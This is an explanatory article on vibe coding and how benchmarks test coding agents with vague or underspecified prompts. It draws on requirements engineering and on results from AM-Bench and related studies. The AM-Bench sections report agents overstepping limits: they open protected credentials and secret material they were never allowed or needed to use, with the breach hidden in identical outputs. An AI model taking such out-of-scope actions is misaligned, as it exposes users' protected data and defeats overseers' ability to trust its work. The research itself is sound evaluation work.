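# Vibe coding as a test of autonomous coding agents

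## What vibe coding is and how it became a test

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person describes a program in ordinary language, an AI system writes it, and the person judges the result by trying it out, reading little or none of the code. The AI system is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It usually works as a coding agent, editing files, running commands and testing its own work over many steps without a person directing each one. Since 2025, researchers and hobbyists have also used vibe coding to test agents. They give an agent the kind of short request a vibe coder might type, then check how fully the resulting program does what the person wanted.

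### A name for not reading the code

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in early February 2025. He described talking to a coding tool by voice, accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back in without comment. When a bug would not go away, he asked for random changes until it did. He wanted to "forget that the code even exists", and he thought the approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Six weeks later, *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), used the post to define vibe coding narrowly as building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". By that definition, someone who reads and tests the model's code and can explain it to a colleague is not vibe coding, even if they typed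 none of it.

The meaning of "vibe coding" soon widened. In March, Merriam-Webster's entry *vibe coding* (2025) still defined it narrowly as writing code "in a somewhat careless fashion" with AI help, and warned that the meaning might change. In November the dictionary publisher Collins made it Word of the Year, and The Jordan Times reported the new definition in *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary* as software development that uses AI to turn natural language into code, which covers nearly everyone who programs with AI. By February 2026 the engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, was complaining that it had become a "suitcase term" for both weekend hacks and disciplined professional work. Karpathy had meanwhile coined "agentic engineering" for the professional kind, as Gutowska (2026) recounts in *What is agentic engineering?*. Even that distinction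 has proved hard to maintain. Willison, who had drawn it most firmly, admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) that he no longer reviewed every line his agents wrote, even for production software.

Researchers tend to use the wide sense. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes vibe coding as engineers prompting an agent to do complex tasks "with little supervision". *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as developers checking outcomes instead of reading the code line by line. But the narrow sense has influenced grading. *Vibe Coding Ate My Homework* (Barbour, 2026) gives no credit to a program that is mostly right but crashes, because a user who never looks at the code cannot be expected to repair it.

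### Games from a single prompt

Informal tests of this kind, mostly games, came before the formal benchmarks. Senko Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* is a running collection of five: Minesweeper, the crate-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a small real-time strategy game, a Minecraft-like world of blocks and a flight simulator. Each has one fixed prompt, and Rašić sends no follow-ups. For Minesweeper, he asks for a "beautiful and fully functional" clone in a single file. The 2025 entries, from models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all Minesweeper. By late 2026 coding agents were building the larger games. GPT-6.2 Sol made the flight simulator in 21 minutes for a dollar, and Claude Fable 5.2 made the strategy game in 27 minutes for $10.50. Willison does a similar test with a one-line prompt, asking each model for a web page implementing Space Invaders, as he describes on his page *8 posts tagged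 “space-invaders”*.

Rašić records the cost, the time and the tool but gives no scores, so readers have to play the strategy games to find out which is better. A few entries had help. He fixed syntax errors by hand in one Minesweeper, and Claude Sonnet 5 got a bug report and a second attempt at its strategy game.

Hanselman (2026), in *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, points out that in such tests the word "Minecraft" conveys much of what the model should build, and suggests trying the same prompt without it. A model trained on years of writing about Minecraft needs no explanation of digging and stacking blocks. Rašić's strategy game prompt relies on three famous games in the same way, lists what the player can do, and rules out multiplayer, sound and computer opponents. It specifies a good deal for its length but leaves some things unclear. For example, the player "should uncover the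 whole map", which could be the way to win or just a description of exploring.

### The parts of an evaluation

To measure an agent's performance with a score rather than an impression, an evaluator has to standardize more than the prompt. The agent being tested is a model combined with a harness, the software around the model. The model reads the available information and proposes the next action, while the harness supplies its tools, manages the text it sees and runs the loop of actions. (Codex and Claude Code, which recur in Rašić's list, are harnesses.) The agent receives the prompt and a workspace, an isolated copy of a computer environment that may be empty or contain an existing project. When the agent stops or runs out of time, the evaluator checks the workspace with tests the agent never saw, such as a script that submits a form and looks for the new entry. A score summarizes the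 results over many tasks.

A coding agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software wrapped around the model. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built 242 tasks from recorded sessions and tested 12 combinations of model and harness on them. Changing only the harness moved the same model's score by up to 8.4 percentage points, so a ranking of models also partly reflects the harnesses used.

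Luck also affects the results. When Lu and colleagues gave a task to the same combination three times, it passed on some attempts and failed on others in 22.8% of cases. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, so it doesn't show this variation. Two other measures do: pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k only if all of them do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents, one that succeeds once in three tries on every task and another that succeeds every time on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 33%, but the first has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of zero, while the second scores 33% on both. Someone who cannot read code would have reason to prefer the second, because they cannot easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

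### Three kinds of request

In the oldest coding tests, the task is to write a single function, such as "Write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list, or None if the list is empty." You can check the answer by calling the function a few times.

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, long the standard tests for coding agents, use problem reports from real software projects on GitHub. A typical report might read: "parse_date('') raises a ValueError in version 2.3. It should return None, as parse_time('') does." The agent must find the fault in a large body of code, but the report describes what the repaired program should do.

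A vibe-coding request could be "Make a web page where my choir can sign up for the spring concert." No code exists yet. The person has described the page's purpose but left out how to build it and much of what it should do.

Those two omissions are different, and much of the confusion about vibe-coding tests comes from treating them as one. Barbour gives an example of the first. The high-level prompt "Show me the numbers 1 to 10" doesn't say how to build the program, but the correct output is clear. A lower-level version would ask for an array and a loop that prints each element. Barbour wrote five simple tasks at three levels of technical detail, expecting the technical versions to do better. After he corrected the automatic grader's mistakes, 18 of 20 runs passed at the plainest level and 16 of 20 at the most technical. With four small models and a gap of two programs, the results can't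 show which level works better, but they give no sign that leaving out the "how" did any harm.

An underspecified prompt lacks information needed to settle what counts as a correct result. The choir request can be written both ways:

| | High-level but complete | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Make a web page where my choir can sign up to sing in the spring concert. People enter a name and pick soprano, alto, tenor or bass. Take ten per part, then show 'full'. Each name can sign up once. Everyone sees the same list, and it is still there tomorrow." | "Make a web page where my choir can sign up for the spring concert." |
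| Left to the agent | Layout, programming language, storage, order of work | All of that, and also whether there is a limit, who sees the list and whether a name can appear twice |
| Where the missing answers lie | Any design that behaves as described will do | In convention, in files the agent can read, or with the person who asked |
| What a failed check can mean | A fault in planning or coding | A fault in planning or coding, or a different reading of the request |

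A task can be underspecified in two ways. It can be ambiguous, with wording that allows several reasonable readings, or it can have missing information, with a needed requirement left out. Huang and colleagues produced both from a task that asked for a precise count of the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with missing information identified the file but didn't specify what to deliver.

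No prompt is complete in every respect, so completeness depends on what the evaluator intends to check. The short choir request is complete enough if the hidden tests only enter a name and look for it on the list, but underspecified if they also try to sign up an eleventh soprano. For the same reason, a prompt's length is a poor guide to its completeness, as "Minecraft" shows. Benchmarks with "vibe" in the name can use either kind of prompt, and some give the agent a full written specification of a web application.

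### Why evaluators use such prompts

The reason they give most often is realism. According to *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), coding benchmarks still mainly pose fully specified tasks with no user present, which is not how people ask. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and agents, with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench. In the real sessions, 88% of requests contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% in the benchmarks. A benchmark report might give the failure, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behaviour, where a user would write "this crashes on empty input—fix it". When Kim and colleagues cut benchmark tasks down to match the real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average. That effect is smaller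 than the largest harness effect Lu and colleagues found on their own tasks.

The realism argument is incomplete, however, because Kim and colleagues counted only the first message of each session, and real users go on talking. Lu and colleagues found that 87.6% of their reconstructed tasks depended on requirements that the developer added, clarified or revised later in the conversation. According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the most common kind of user in SWE-chat was an expert "nitpicker" who vibe codes, criticises each version and keeps adding requirements. So a sparse first message is realistic, but grading the agent's work without sending any further messages is much less so.

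Evaluators also want tests that leave the best agents room to improve, because a test that every strong agent passes cannot distinguish between them. Ge and colleagues report that SWE-bench scores rose from 12.5% for an early agent to 53% for a later one on a human-checked subset, and the models of late 2026 are well past that generation. Evaluators therefore need harder tasks, but a task can be hard without being vague. Lu and colleagues write out every requirement for the agent, and their best combination still solved only 39.3% of the tasks.

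The reason specific to vague prompts is to test interpretation and planning as well as coding. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) starts from a full requirements document for a web page and has a language model condense it into a "deliberately vague" request, to test the agent's "understanding and reasoning ability". The request must still touch on every function in the document, so it falls between the two columns of the table, keeping the features but not the details. A high-level but complete prompt can show whether an agent plans well, since the agent has to break a purpose down into files, data and steps. It reveals little about how the agent handles missing information, because it omits nothing that the tests check.

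### When there is no single right answer

One objection is that a vague task may have many right answers. If the choir director never mentioned a limit, a page without one is not a mistake, and an evaluator who fails it is grading the agent on its ability to guess what the director wanted.

To grade an agent's work, the evaluator needs a reference specification, a full statement of what the person wanted that the agent sees only in part or not at all. Huang and colleagues write one for each of their 48 tasks and use it unchanged to grade six versions in which something has been made vague or removed. This gives every run a definite score, and because the same agent also attempts the full version, it shows how much an omission lowers that score. A failure is not always the agent's fault, because restrictions that nobody stated still count in the grading, and an agent that stops to ask about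 them gets no reply.

A failure can count against the agent only if the agent could have found the missing answer from convention, from the workspace or by asking the user. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. The opening messages keep the intent of a GitHub report but omit details needed for the solution.

The hidden tests must also not require anything the reference leaves open. A test may wrongly reject a valid solution that the test's author did not foresee, or accept an incomplete one. Lu and colleagues check for both faults before using a test. They run it on programs written to break one requirement, which it should reject, and on the work of a solver that has not seen the reference solution, which it should accept if correct. These checks brought the tests' verdicts 7 to 9 points closer to the correct ones.

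Even carefully written prompts can be underspecified. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, examined DeepSWE, whose tasks software engineers wrote from scratch and reviewed. It found that 29 of the 113 prompts were underspecified, meaning that they failed to state some requirement that most of the models with passing solutions skipped. On those tasks, even an auditor could not always tell whether a solution that differed from the reference had violated the prompt.

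## How a short prompt implies requirements it does not state

Every prompt leaves some requirements for the agent to work out. How hard that is depends on where the missing answers lie.

Suppose four friends (Ana, Ben, and a couple named Cleo and Dan) have a small website for planning holidays together. Ana opens the site's code in a coding agent and types, "Add bill splitting so my friends and I can settle up." The workspace also contains a file of expenses from last year's trip. A finished version would have to meet about fifteen requirements, and Ana has stated two of them.

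| How the agent could learn it | Requirements |
|---|---|
| From the request | Members can enter a bill and split it. The site shows who owes whom. |
| From convention | The shares add up to the total. Bills are still there after the page reloads. Members can correct a mistyped amount. Members can record a repayment made in cash. |
| From the workspace | The new page uses the site's existing logins. Euros and Swiss francs have separate balances, as in last year's file. |
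| From law, security or safety | Strangers cannot see the debts. Text typed into a bill's description cannot run as code. A member who leaves can have their data deleted, if privacy law applies. |
| Only by asking | Whether a couple counts as one share or two. Whether debts cancel out around the group. |
| Left to the agent's taste | Colours and layout. The wording of messages. |

A requirement can move to another row when the circumstances change. If the workspace were empty, for example, only Ana could tell the agent about the two currencies.

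Other researchers sort missing information by type. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing details from tasks, distinguishes goals, constraints, inputs and context, and Huang and colleagues use a similar scheme. These categories don't show where to find the missing information. A missing constraint could be in a configuration file, in a statute or known only to Ana.

The workspace can also show that a request is mistaken. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The user asks the agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the request exactly will charge customers twice.

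Matters of taste are hard to separate from wishes that only the user knows. Ana may not care about the colours, or she may care and not mention it. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) compared AI systems that question a user to draw out unstated requirements. The users had wishes about style, but two ordinary conversational interviewers rarely explored them and uncovered almost none, while a system with a structured guide to the topics scored 0.55.

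### Goals, constraints and tacit knowledge

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. Its practitioners have to produce complete requirements from what the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Requirements Engineering*, calls "incomplete, imprecise, and sparse material". Van Lamsweerde's earlier survey, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), starts from the goals a system should achieve and notes that people usually leave them implicit.

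Van Lamsweerde uses the term "achieve" goals for those that require something to happen eventually. "Maintain" and "avoid" goals are constraints on what may happen at any time. Settling up is an achieve goal, making sure the shares always add up is a maintain goal, and never letting a stranger see the debts is an avoid goal. Ana mentioned only what she wanted to happen, so an agent could do everything she asked and still break several constraints. An evaluator can confirm an achieve goal by watching it happen once, but has to test a constraint by trying to break it.

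"Soft" goals, such as being pleasant to use, have no clear point at which a program satisfies them. Accuracy goals require the software's records to match the world, and according to van Lamsweerde, analysts often overlook them. If Ben pays Ana back in cash and the site has no way to record it, the site will keep showing a debt that no longer exists.

Goals also provide a test of whether a list of requirements is complete. Van Lamsweerde writes it as

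R, As, D ⊨ g

Here R is the set of requirements on the software, As the assumptions about its users and surroundings, D the known facts about the subject, and g a goal. Together, R, As and D must guarantee every goal without contradicting one another. Suppose the goal is that the friends cover each bill exactly, and assume that they always pay the amount the site shows. If three of them share a €100 dinner and the software rounds each share to the nearest cent, each pays €33.33, for a total of €99.99. The payments fall one cent short of the bill, so R is missing a requirement that the software assign the leftover cent to somebody.

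Analysts find unstated requirements by asking how a goal could be met, and unstated goals by asking why someone wants a feature. A coding agent can do the same before it writes anything. The method also discourages inventing requirements, because a requirement is relevant only if a goal depends on it. For example, Ana might enjoy a chart of the group's spending, but she does not need one to settle up.

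According to *Unknown knowns* (2011), a customer may leave requirements unstated because they withhold knowledge for personal advantage, fail to see that it matters, cannot put it into words, or do not realise they have it. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that leaving things unsaid is normal and efficient, provided both sides share the same understanding.

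When an analyst and a customer assume different things, a question may reveal it by accident. For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016) staged 34 interviews between an analyst and people with ideas for new software. In one, an art historian wanted a system for attributing paintings to artists. The analyst asked whether the pictures were .jpg or .tiff files, and only then learned that no digital archive existed. The historian had known this but hadn't thought it relevant.

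Ferrari and colleagues worry most about misunderstandings that nobody notices. The analyst chooses a wrong reading that fits everything else the customer has said, and so has no reason to ask. An agent that assumes a couple counts as two people could make the same mistake. The program would run, the sums would be correct, and nothing would suggest that Ana meant something else.

In vibe coding, the system that writes the code also interprets the request. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) describes programming as "intent mediation", the translation of a person's goals into something a computer can execute. Programmers did this with switches and cables in the 1940s, and later with programming languages whose rules fix what each line means. With vibe coding, a model infers the code instead, which the paper calls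 a shift from "deterministic instruction to probabilistic inference".

People were telling computers what they wanted without specifying the method long before vibe coding. Since the 1970s, they have used the database language SQL to describe a result, and the database system works out how to find it. An SQL query is high-level but complete because it defines the result precisely, whereas Ana's request leaves part of the result unspecified as well as the method.

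### How each sentence narrows the choice

The problem can be stated formally. Let R now stand for the requirements in the reference specification, and let S be the ones that the prompt reveals. Write C(S) for the set of all programs that satisfy every requirement in S. Since S is part of R, any program that satisfies R also satisfies S:

C(R) ⊆ C(S)

The agent sees only the stated requirements, S, but its program is correct only if it meets the full requirements, R. If the prompt is complete, any program that meets S is correct. If it is underspecified, the agent has to add requirements that it infers from convention, the workspace or the user's answers. A prompt can be underspecified because it omits a requirement or because it words one ambiguously, which leaves a weaker requirement that several kinds of program satisfy.

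Liu and colleagues likewise separate stated, inferred and true requirements, but they allow for requests that are wrong as well as incomplete. When a request is wrong, some stated requirements (S) are not among the true ones (R), and a program that follows the request exactly may be unable to succeed.

C(S) contains endlessly many programs, but grouping them by behaviour shows how the set narrows. Suppose Ana's request leaves five questions open, each with two possible answers. That gives 2⁵, or 32, kinds of program. Each sentence she adds settles one question and halves the number of kinds.

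| Sentence added | Kinds of program left | Where the agent could have learned it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | |
| "Count a couple as two people." | 16 | Only from Ana |
| "If I owe Ben and Ben owes Cleo, let me pay Cleo." | 8 | Only from Ana |
| "Keep euros and francs separate." | 4 | Last year's expense file |
| "Make the shares add up to the bill." | 2 | Convention |
| "Don't let strangers see our debts." | 1 | Basic security |

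Ana would need to write only the sentences about couples and about debts, since a capable agent could work out the rest. The numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because real choices have more than two options and affect one another.

Some sentences in a prompt exclude programs without settling any of these questions. "Write it in Python" rules out programs in other languages but leaves all 32 kinds of behaviour possible.

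*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often met requirements the prompt left out, but did so inconsistently. It used automatic checks for 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and varied which ones the prompt included. When a model was updated, its behaviour was more likely to get worse on unstated requirements than on stated ones. Stating every requirement in one prompt also hurt performance, because the models of the time struggled to follow long, complex instructions.

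### When a hidden test is fair

A second group of friends might have the same website and files and send the same request, but count a couple as one share. For a €100 dinner with all four present, Ben owes €25 under Ana's rule and €33.33 under theirs. An agent that cannot ask cannot tell the two groups apart, so any program it builds with a single fixed rule will be wrong for one of them. Passing a hidden test of how the program treats couples would then depend on a lucky guess.

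The same argument applies to any requirement. A test of a requirement is fair only if the agent could have inferred the requirement from the prompt and common knowledge, found it in the workspace or learned it by asking the user. More precisely, every specification compatible with all of this evidence must include the requirement. The test about couples becomes fair if a user is available to answer the agent's question.

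A test of unstated requirements can be very hard even when it is fair. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which human reviewers checked that the agent could infer every hidden requirement from the workspace, and that no file stated it outright. Eight frontier models completed 61% to 83% of the tasks on their first submission when given the full specification, but their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when given only the user's partial instruction. In a quarter of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent had substituted its own rule for one that the project documented.

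Evaluators can also break the condition by accident when they shorten a prompt. In an example from Pu and colleagues, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves "Find me all users". An agent that returns everyone answers the new prompt correctly but fails the original test. To catch such cases, Pu and colleagues look for shortened tasks on which every attempt fails with the same result. They have a language model judge whether that result correctly answers the new prompt, and discard the task if it does.

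*TestJack* expresses a similar condition in terms of behaviour. The official tests should check only what the prompt requires, explicitly or by implication, and the reference solution should do everything the prompt requires. The reference solution will also have incidental features, such as listing the newest bills first, that other programs don't need to copy. Implied requirements are difficult because what a prompt implies depends on what its reader already knows. The prompt's author may consider a requirement obvious when the agent has no way to infer it.

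*TestJack* counts an unstated requirement as inferable if at least half of the models with passing solutions usually meet it. This is practical, but several models may misinterpret a prompt in the same way, or infer a requirement but not implement it because ordinary tests give no credit for it.

The leftover cent is a borderline case. It is fair to test that the shares add up to €100, since anyone would expect that. But unless the agent can ask who should bear the extra cent, it is unfair to test that the person who paid the bill does, because giving it to someone else would be just as reasonable.

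One of the DeepSWE benchmark tasks that *TestJack* examined has the same problem. It involves a scrolling text display with a flag called `is_following_end`, and the prompt doesn't define what the flag should report when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, the reference solution reports "false" for an empty display, while all 30 audited solutions report "true". Both readings of the prompt are reasonable. DeepSWE's own tests accept both because they check the starting state only with automatic scrolling on, where the readings agree. A new test based on the reference solution would have failed all 30 audited solutions.

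Deleting a former member's data is borderline for a different reason. Ana may never have thought about it, so asking her whether she wants it may not help. Ferrari and colleagues saw this in an interview about a smart elevator, where neither the customer nor the analyst thought of safety certification. But the agent can ask about the facts that decide whether privacy law applies. European privacy law exempts purely personal or household activities, and the exemption probably covers four friends sharing holiday bills. If Ana replies that she plans to offer the site to the public in Europe, a test for deletion becomes fair, even though she never asked for it.

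### Wishes that nobody voiced

The objection to the fairness condition is that users do not follow it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which studies requirements that users expect but never state, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. If the phone then silences a call from an emergency contact, the user probably won't be satisfied, even though the assistant followed the instruction. Vibe coders judge similarly, by what the program does. In the formal model of vibe coding by Ge and colleagues, the developer writes instructions and separately accepts or rejects the result, and the model does not limit that decision to what the instructions contained.

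Liu and colleagues examined 100 of the recorded SWE-chat sessions and found that in 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, based on evidence that included any results and errors that had appeared by then. Users also wanted the other 48%, but a test that doesn't let the agent ask questions could not fairly include them.

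Even asking the user would not have uncovered every unstated requirement, because people form some wishes only when they see what the agent proposes. In an example from Meske and colleagues, a user asks for an app to save and rate the coffees they have tried. After the AI suggests a list of features, the user also asks to record tasting notes and the roaster. A reference specification written before that conversation might have omitted both.

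The objection is strongest when applied to many users at once. An agent that cannot ask questions cannot know whether Ana's group counts a couple as one share or two. But if nine groups in ten count two, an agent that assumes two will satisfy more people. Knowing what people usually want is an ability that tests restricted to fair requirements do not measure. To measure it, an evaluator would need to know what many people meant by the same request. If a benchmark has only one author's specification per task, an agent that makes the better guess can still fail because that author wanted something unusual.

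## Experiments that remove information from a task

An evaluator can measure how much an agent depends on one sentence of a request by running the task with and without that sentence. Suppose an agent builds Ana's bill-splitting page twenty times from a complete request, and 15 of the pages pass the hidden tests. The evaluator then deletes "Count a couple as two people" from the request, restores the site to its original state and runs the agent twenty more times. If only 6 pages pass, the success rate has fallen by 45 percentage points. The site, the agent and the tests were the same both times, so the missing sentence is the likely cause.

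Comparing clear and vague descriptions of the same task is more informative than comparing different tasks, because the vague tasks might also be harder. For this reason, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, changed only the descriptions of programming problems and kept the solutions, tests and grading software the same. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) likewise compares each original requirement with four ambiguous versions, using the same tests. *The Specification Gap* (2026) removes information in stages, from full documentation of a piece of code to only its method signatures, which can also show where performance starts to fall.

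### Forty-eight tasks in seven versions

AM-Bench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, applies this design to 48 tasks. They adapted 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line jobs, and 20 from Harness-Bench, which compares harnesses on practical workflows. The tasks include transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and reporting on web traffic. Few resemble building an application, so the results are better evidence of how agents handle missing information in general than of how they do at vibe coding.

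Each task has one full version and six in which a single kind of information is ambiguous or missing. The goal is the result the user wants. The context is what the agent needs to produce it, such as the right source of data. The constraints are limits on what it may access or change. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the six versions and the researchers reviewed them. These examples come from three different tasks:

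| | Full | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: a text file | Count the lines and submit the number | Choose a suitable summary of the file | The file's location, with no instruction about what to produce |
| Context: a sales report | Use the authoritative source and submit the result in a given format | Work out which of the available sources to use | No guidance on sources or on how to submit |
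| Constraints: scheduling a meeting | Do not open protected profiles or validation packets | Do not retrieve clearly secret material, and decide whether a "readiness profile" is needed | No ban, and an invitation to use readiness or validation material |

The agent uses tools made for each task. Some perform the task, some are decoys that offer other goals or sources, and some give access to protected material. The researchers edited the tool descriptions as well as the prompts so that an agent could not recover a deleted detail from the descriptions.

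Huang and colleagues ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each pair of model and harness had three attempts at every version, with five minutes per attempt, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs, or 2,880 per condition.

The grading measures completion and compliance separately, while most coding benchmarks combine them. An agent completes a task if it produces the required output and carries out the required steps. It complies if its action log shows no breach of the constraints in the full version of the task, whether or not it saw them. Success requires both, so an agent that does nothing complies but does not succeed.

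| Condition | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

With full information, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time, so the effect of removing information should be measured from that baseline rather than from 100%. The drops were still large, and in every condition that removed information, success fell on at least 45 of the 48 tasks.

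The agents failed in different ways depending on what was missing. In 80% of the runs without a goal, they kept to the rules but left the job unfinished. When the context was ambiguous, they used about 181,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 107,000 for the full version of the task. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources.

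### Finishing the job by breaking the rules

Removing constraints had almost no effect on the completion rate, which was 77.5% without them and 77.0% with them. In the meeting task, for example, every version asks for three suitable times and a draft invitation and explains how to submit them, so the agent doesn't need the ban on protected material to finish.

Every run that finished had broken a constraint. Another 17.8% of runs broke one without finishing, and the remaining 4.7% complied but did not finish. For example, according to the action logs, GLM-5.3 in Codex used restricted tools in 0.7% of runs with full information and in 99.3% of runs with the constraints missing.

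The finished work may not reveal the breach. In one task, the agent had to write a report from a web server's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this twelve times, using two harnesses and both full and ambiguous constraints, and all twelve reports were byte-identical. It had opened internal records and secret material in only some of those runs, and a vibe coder could not have told which ones by reading the reports.

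### What the zero does and does not show

It seems unreasonable to fail an agent for breaking an unstated rule, and under the fairness condition in the previous section, such a rule should count only if the agent had some way to learn of it. AM-Bench gives no replies to questions, and its prompts with missing constraints do more than omit rules. The meeting prompt tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that "appears useful". The full version warns that the validation packet exposes protected credentials and is not needed, but the version with missing constraints presents the packet as material for the task, so an agent that opens it is doing roughly what the prompt suggests.

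In 2,880 runs, no agent finished the job without breaching the hidden limits, even though the protected material was never necessary. This shows that the agents had little caution of their own. The result does not show that agents disregard limits, since they complied in 98.7% of runs when the limits were clear. It also does not isolate the effect of leaving a rule out, because the researchers removed the rule and added an invitation to break it.

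The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat fairer test, because the prompt still forbids opening anything clearly secret. Compliance in this version was 46.6%. But the tool descriptions present the restricted material as part of the final submission, which gives the agent a reason to think the ban does not apply.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they state what the user has consented to. Removing that statement raised the share of Claude Code's runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The tasks and definition of a breach differ from AM-Bench's, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the much smaller effect is a reason not to treat AM-Bench's near-total non-compliance as the normal result of leaving information out. *Explicit authorization scope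 improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a consistent result from the reverse experiment. When statements of scope were added to requests, none of the agents proposed an action that the researchers had labelled out of scope.

### Rankings that change with the prompt

The models that did best with full information did worst without it.

| Model | Success with full information | Average success in the six other conditions |
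|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |

Agents' rankings change between conditions partly because the conditions require different behaviour. With full information, an agent has to carry out instructions correctly. When the goal is missing, it can succeed only by guessing what the user wanted, and when constraints are ambiguous, it has to hold back. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked last with full information but first with the goal missing.

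The scoring also favours agents that keep going. The two GPT models left around 60% or more of their underspecified runs unfinished without running out of time, compared with about half for the other three. Some of those runs ended with a question to the user, which may have been right but counted as a failure. A ranking based on success alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent stopped for a good reason or because it was confused.

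The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. With ambiguous constraints, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower because it broke more rules. Across the six conditions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts), while GLM-5.3 had the highest pass^3 (success in all three).

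Removing information also changed the ranking of harnesses. NanoBot fell from second with full information to last on average in the underspecified conditions, yet the best single combination in those conditions was GLM-5.3 in NanoBot, at 30.6%. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. So no harness works best with vague requests in general, and someone choosing one would have to test it with the model they plan to use.

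### Estimating the value of a question

To estimate what answers to the agents' questions might have been worth, Huang and colleagues replace the result of every run in which the agent asked:

J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF

For each run, C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise. F is the share of successes in the same agent's three attempts at the full version of the task. J_clar equals J if the agent asked no question and F if it did. The estimated success rate is the average of J_clar over all the runs.

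For example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time with full information might ask a question and get no further in four of ten runs. In the other six it asks nothing and succeeds twice, so the observed success rate is 20%. The formula counts the four runs with questions as 4 × 0.75 = 3 successes, which raises the rate to 50%. The four runs that failed without a question still count as failures, because nobody would have known to help.

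With the goal missing in AM-Bench, the observed success rate was 12.5%, and agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs. Nearly all of the runs with questions (95.2%) had failed. Replacing those failures with full-information results adds successes equal to 76.4% of the runs with questions. A few had succeeded despite the gap, and replacing their results takes away 0.9%. The gain is therefore

0.318 × (0.764 − 0.009) ≈ 0.24

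or 24.1 points before rounding, which brings the estimate to 36.6%. Putting the overall averages straight into the formula would give only about 33%. The main reason is that runs without questions succeeded more often than the overall 12.5%.

| Condition | Runs with a question | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
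| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

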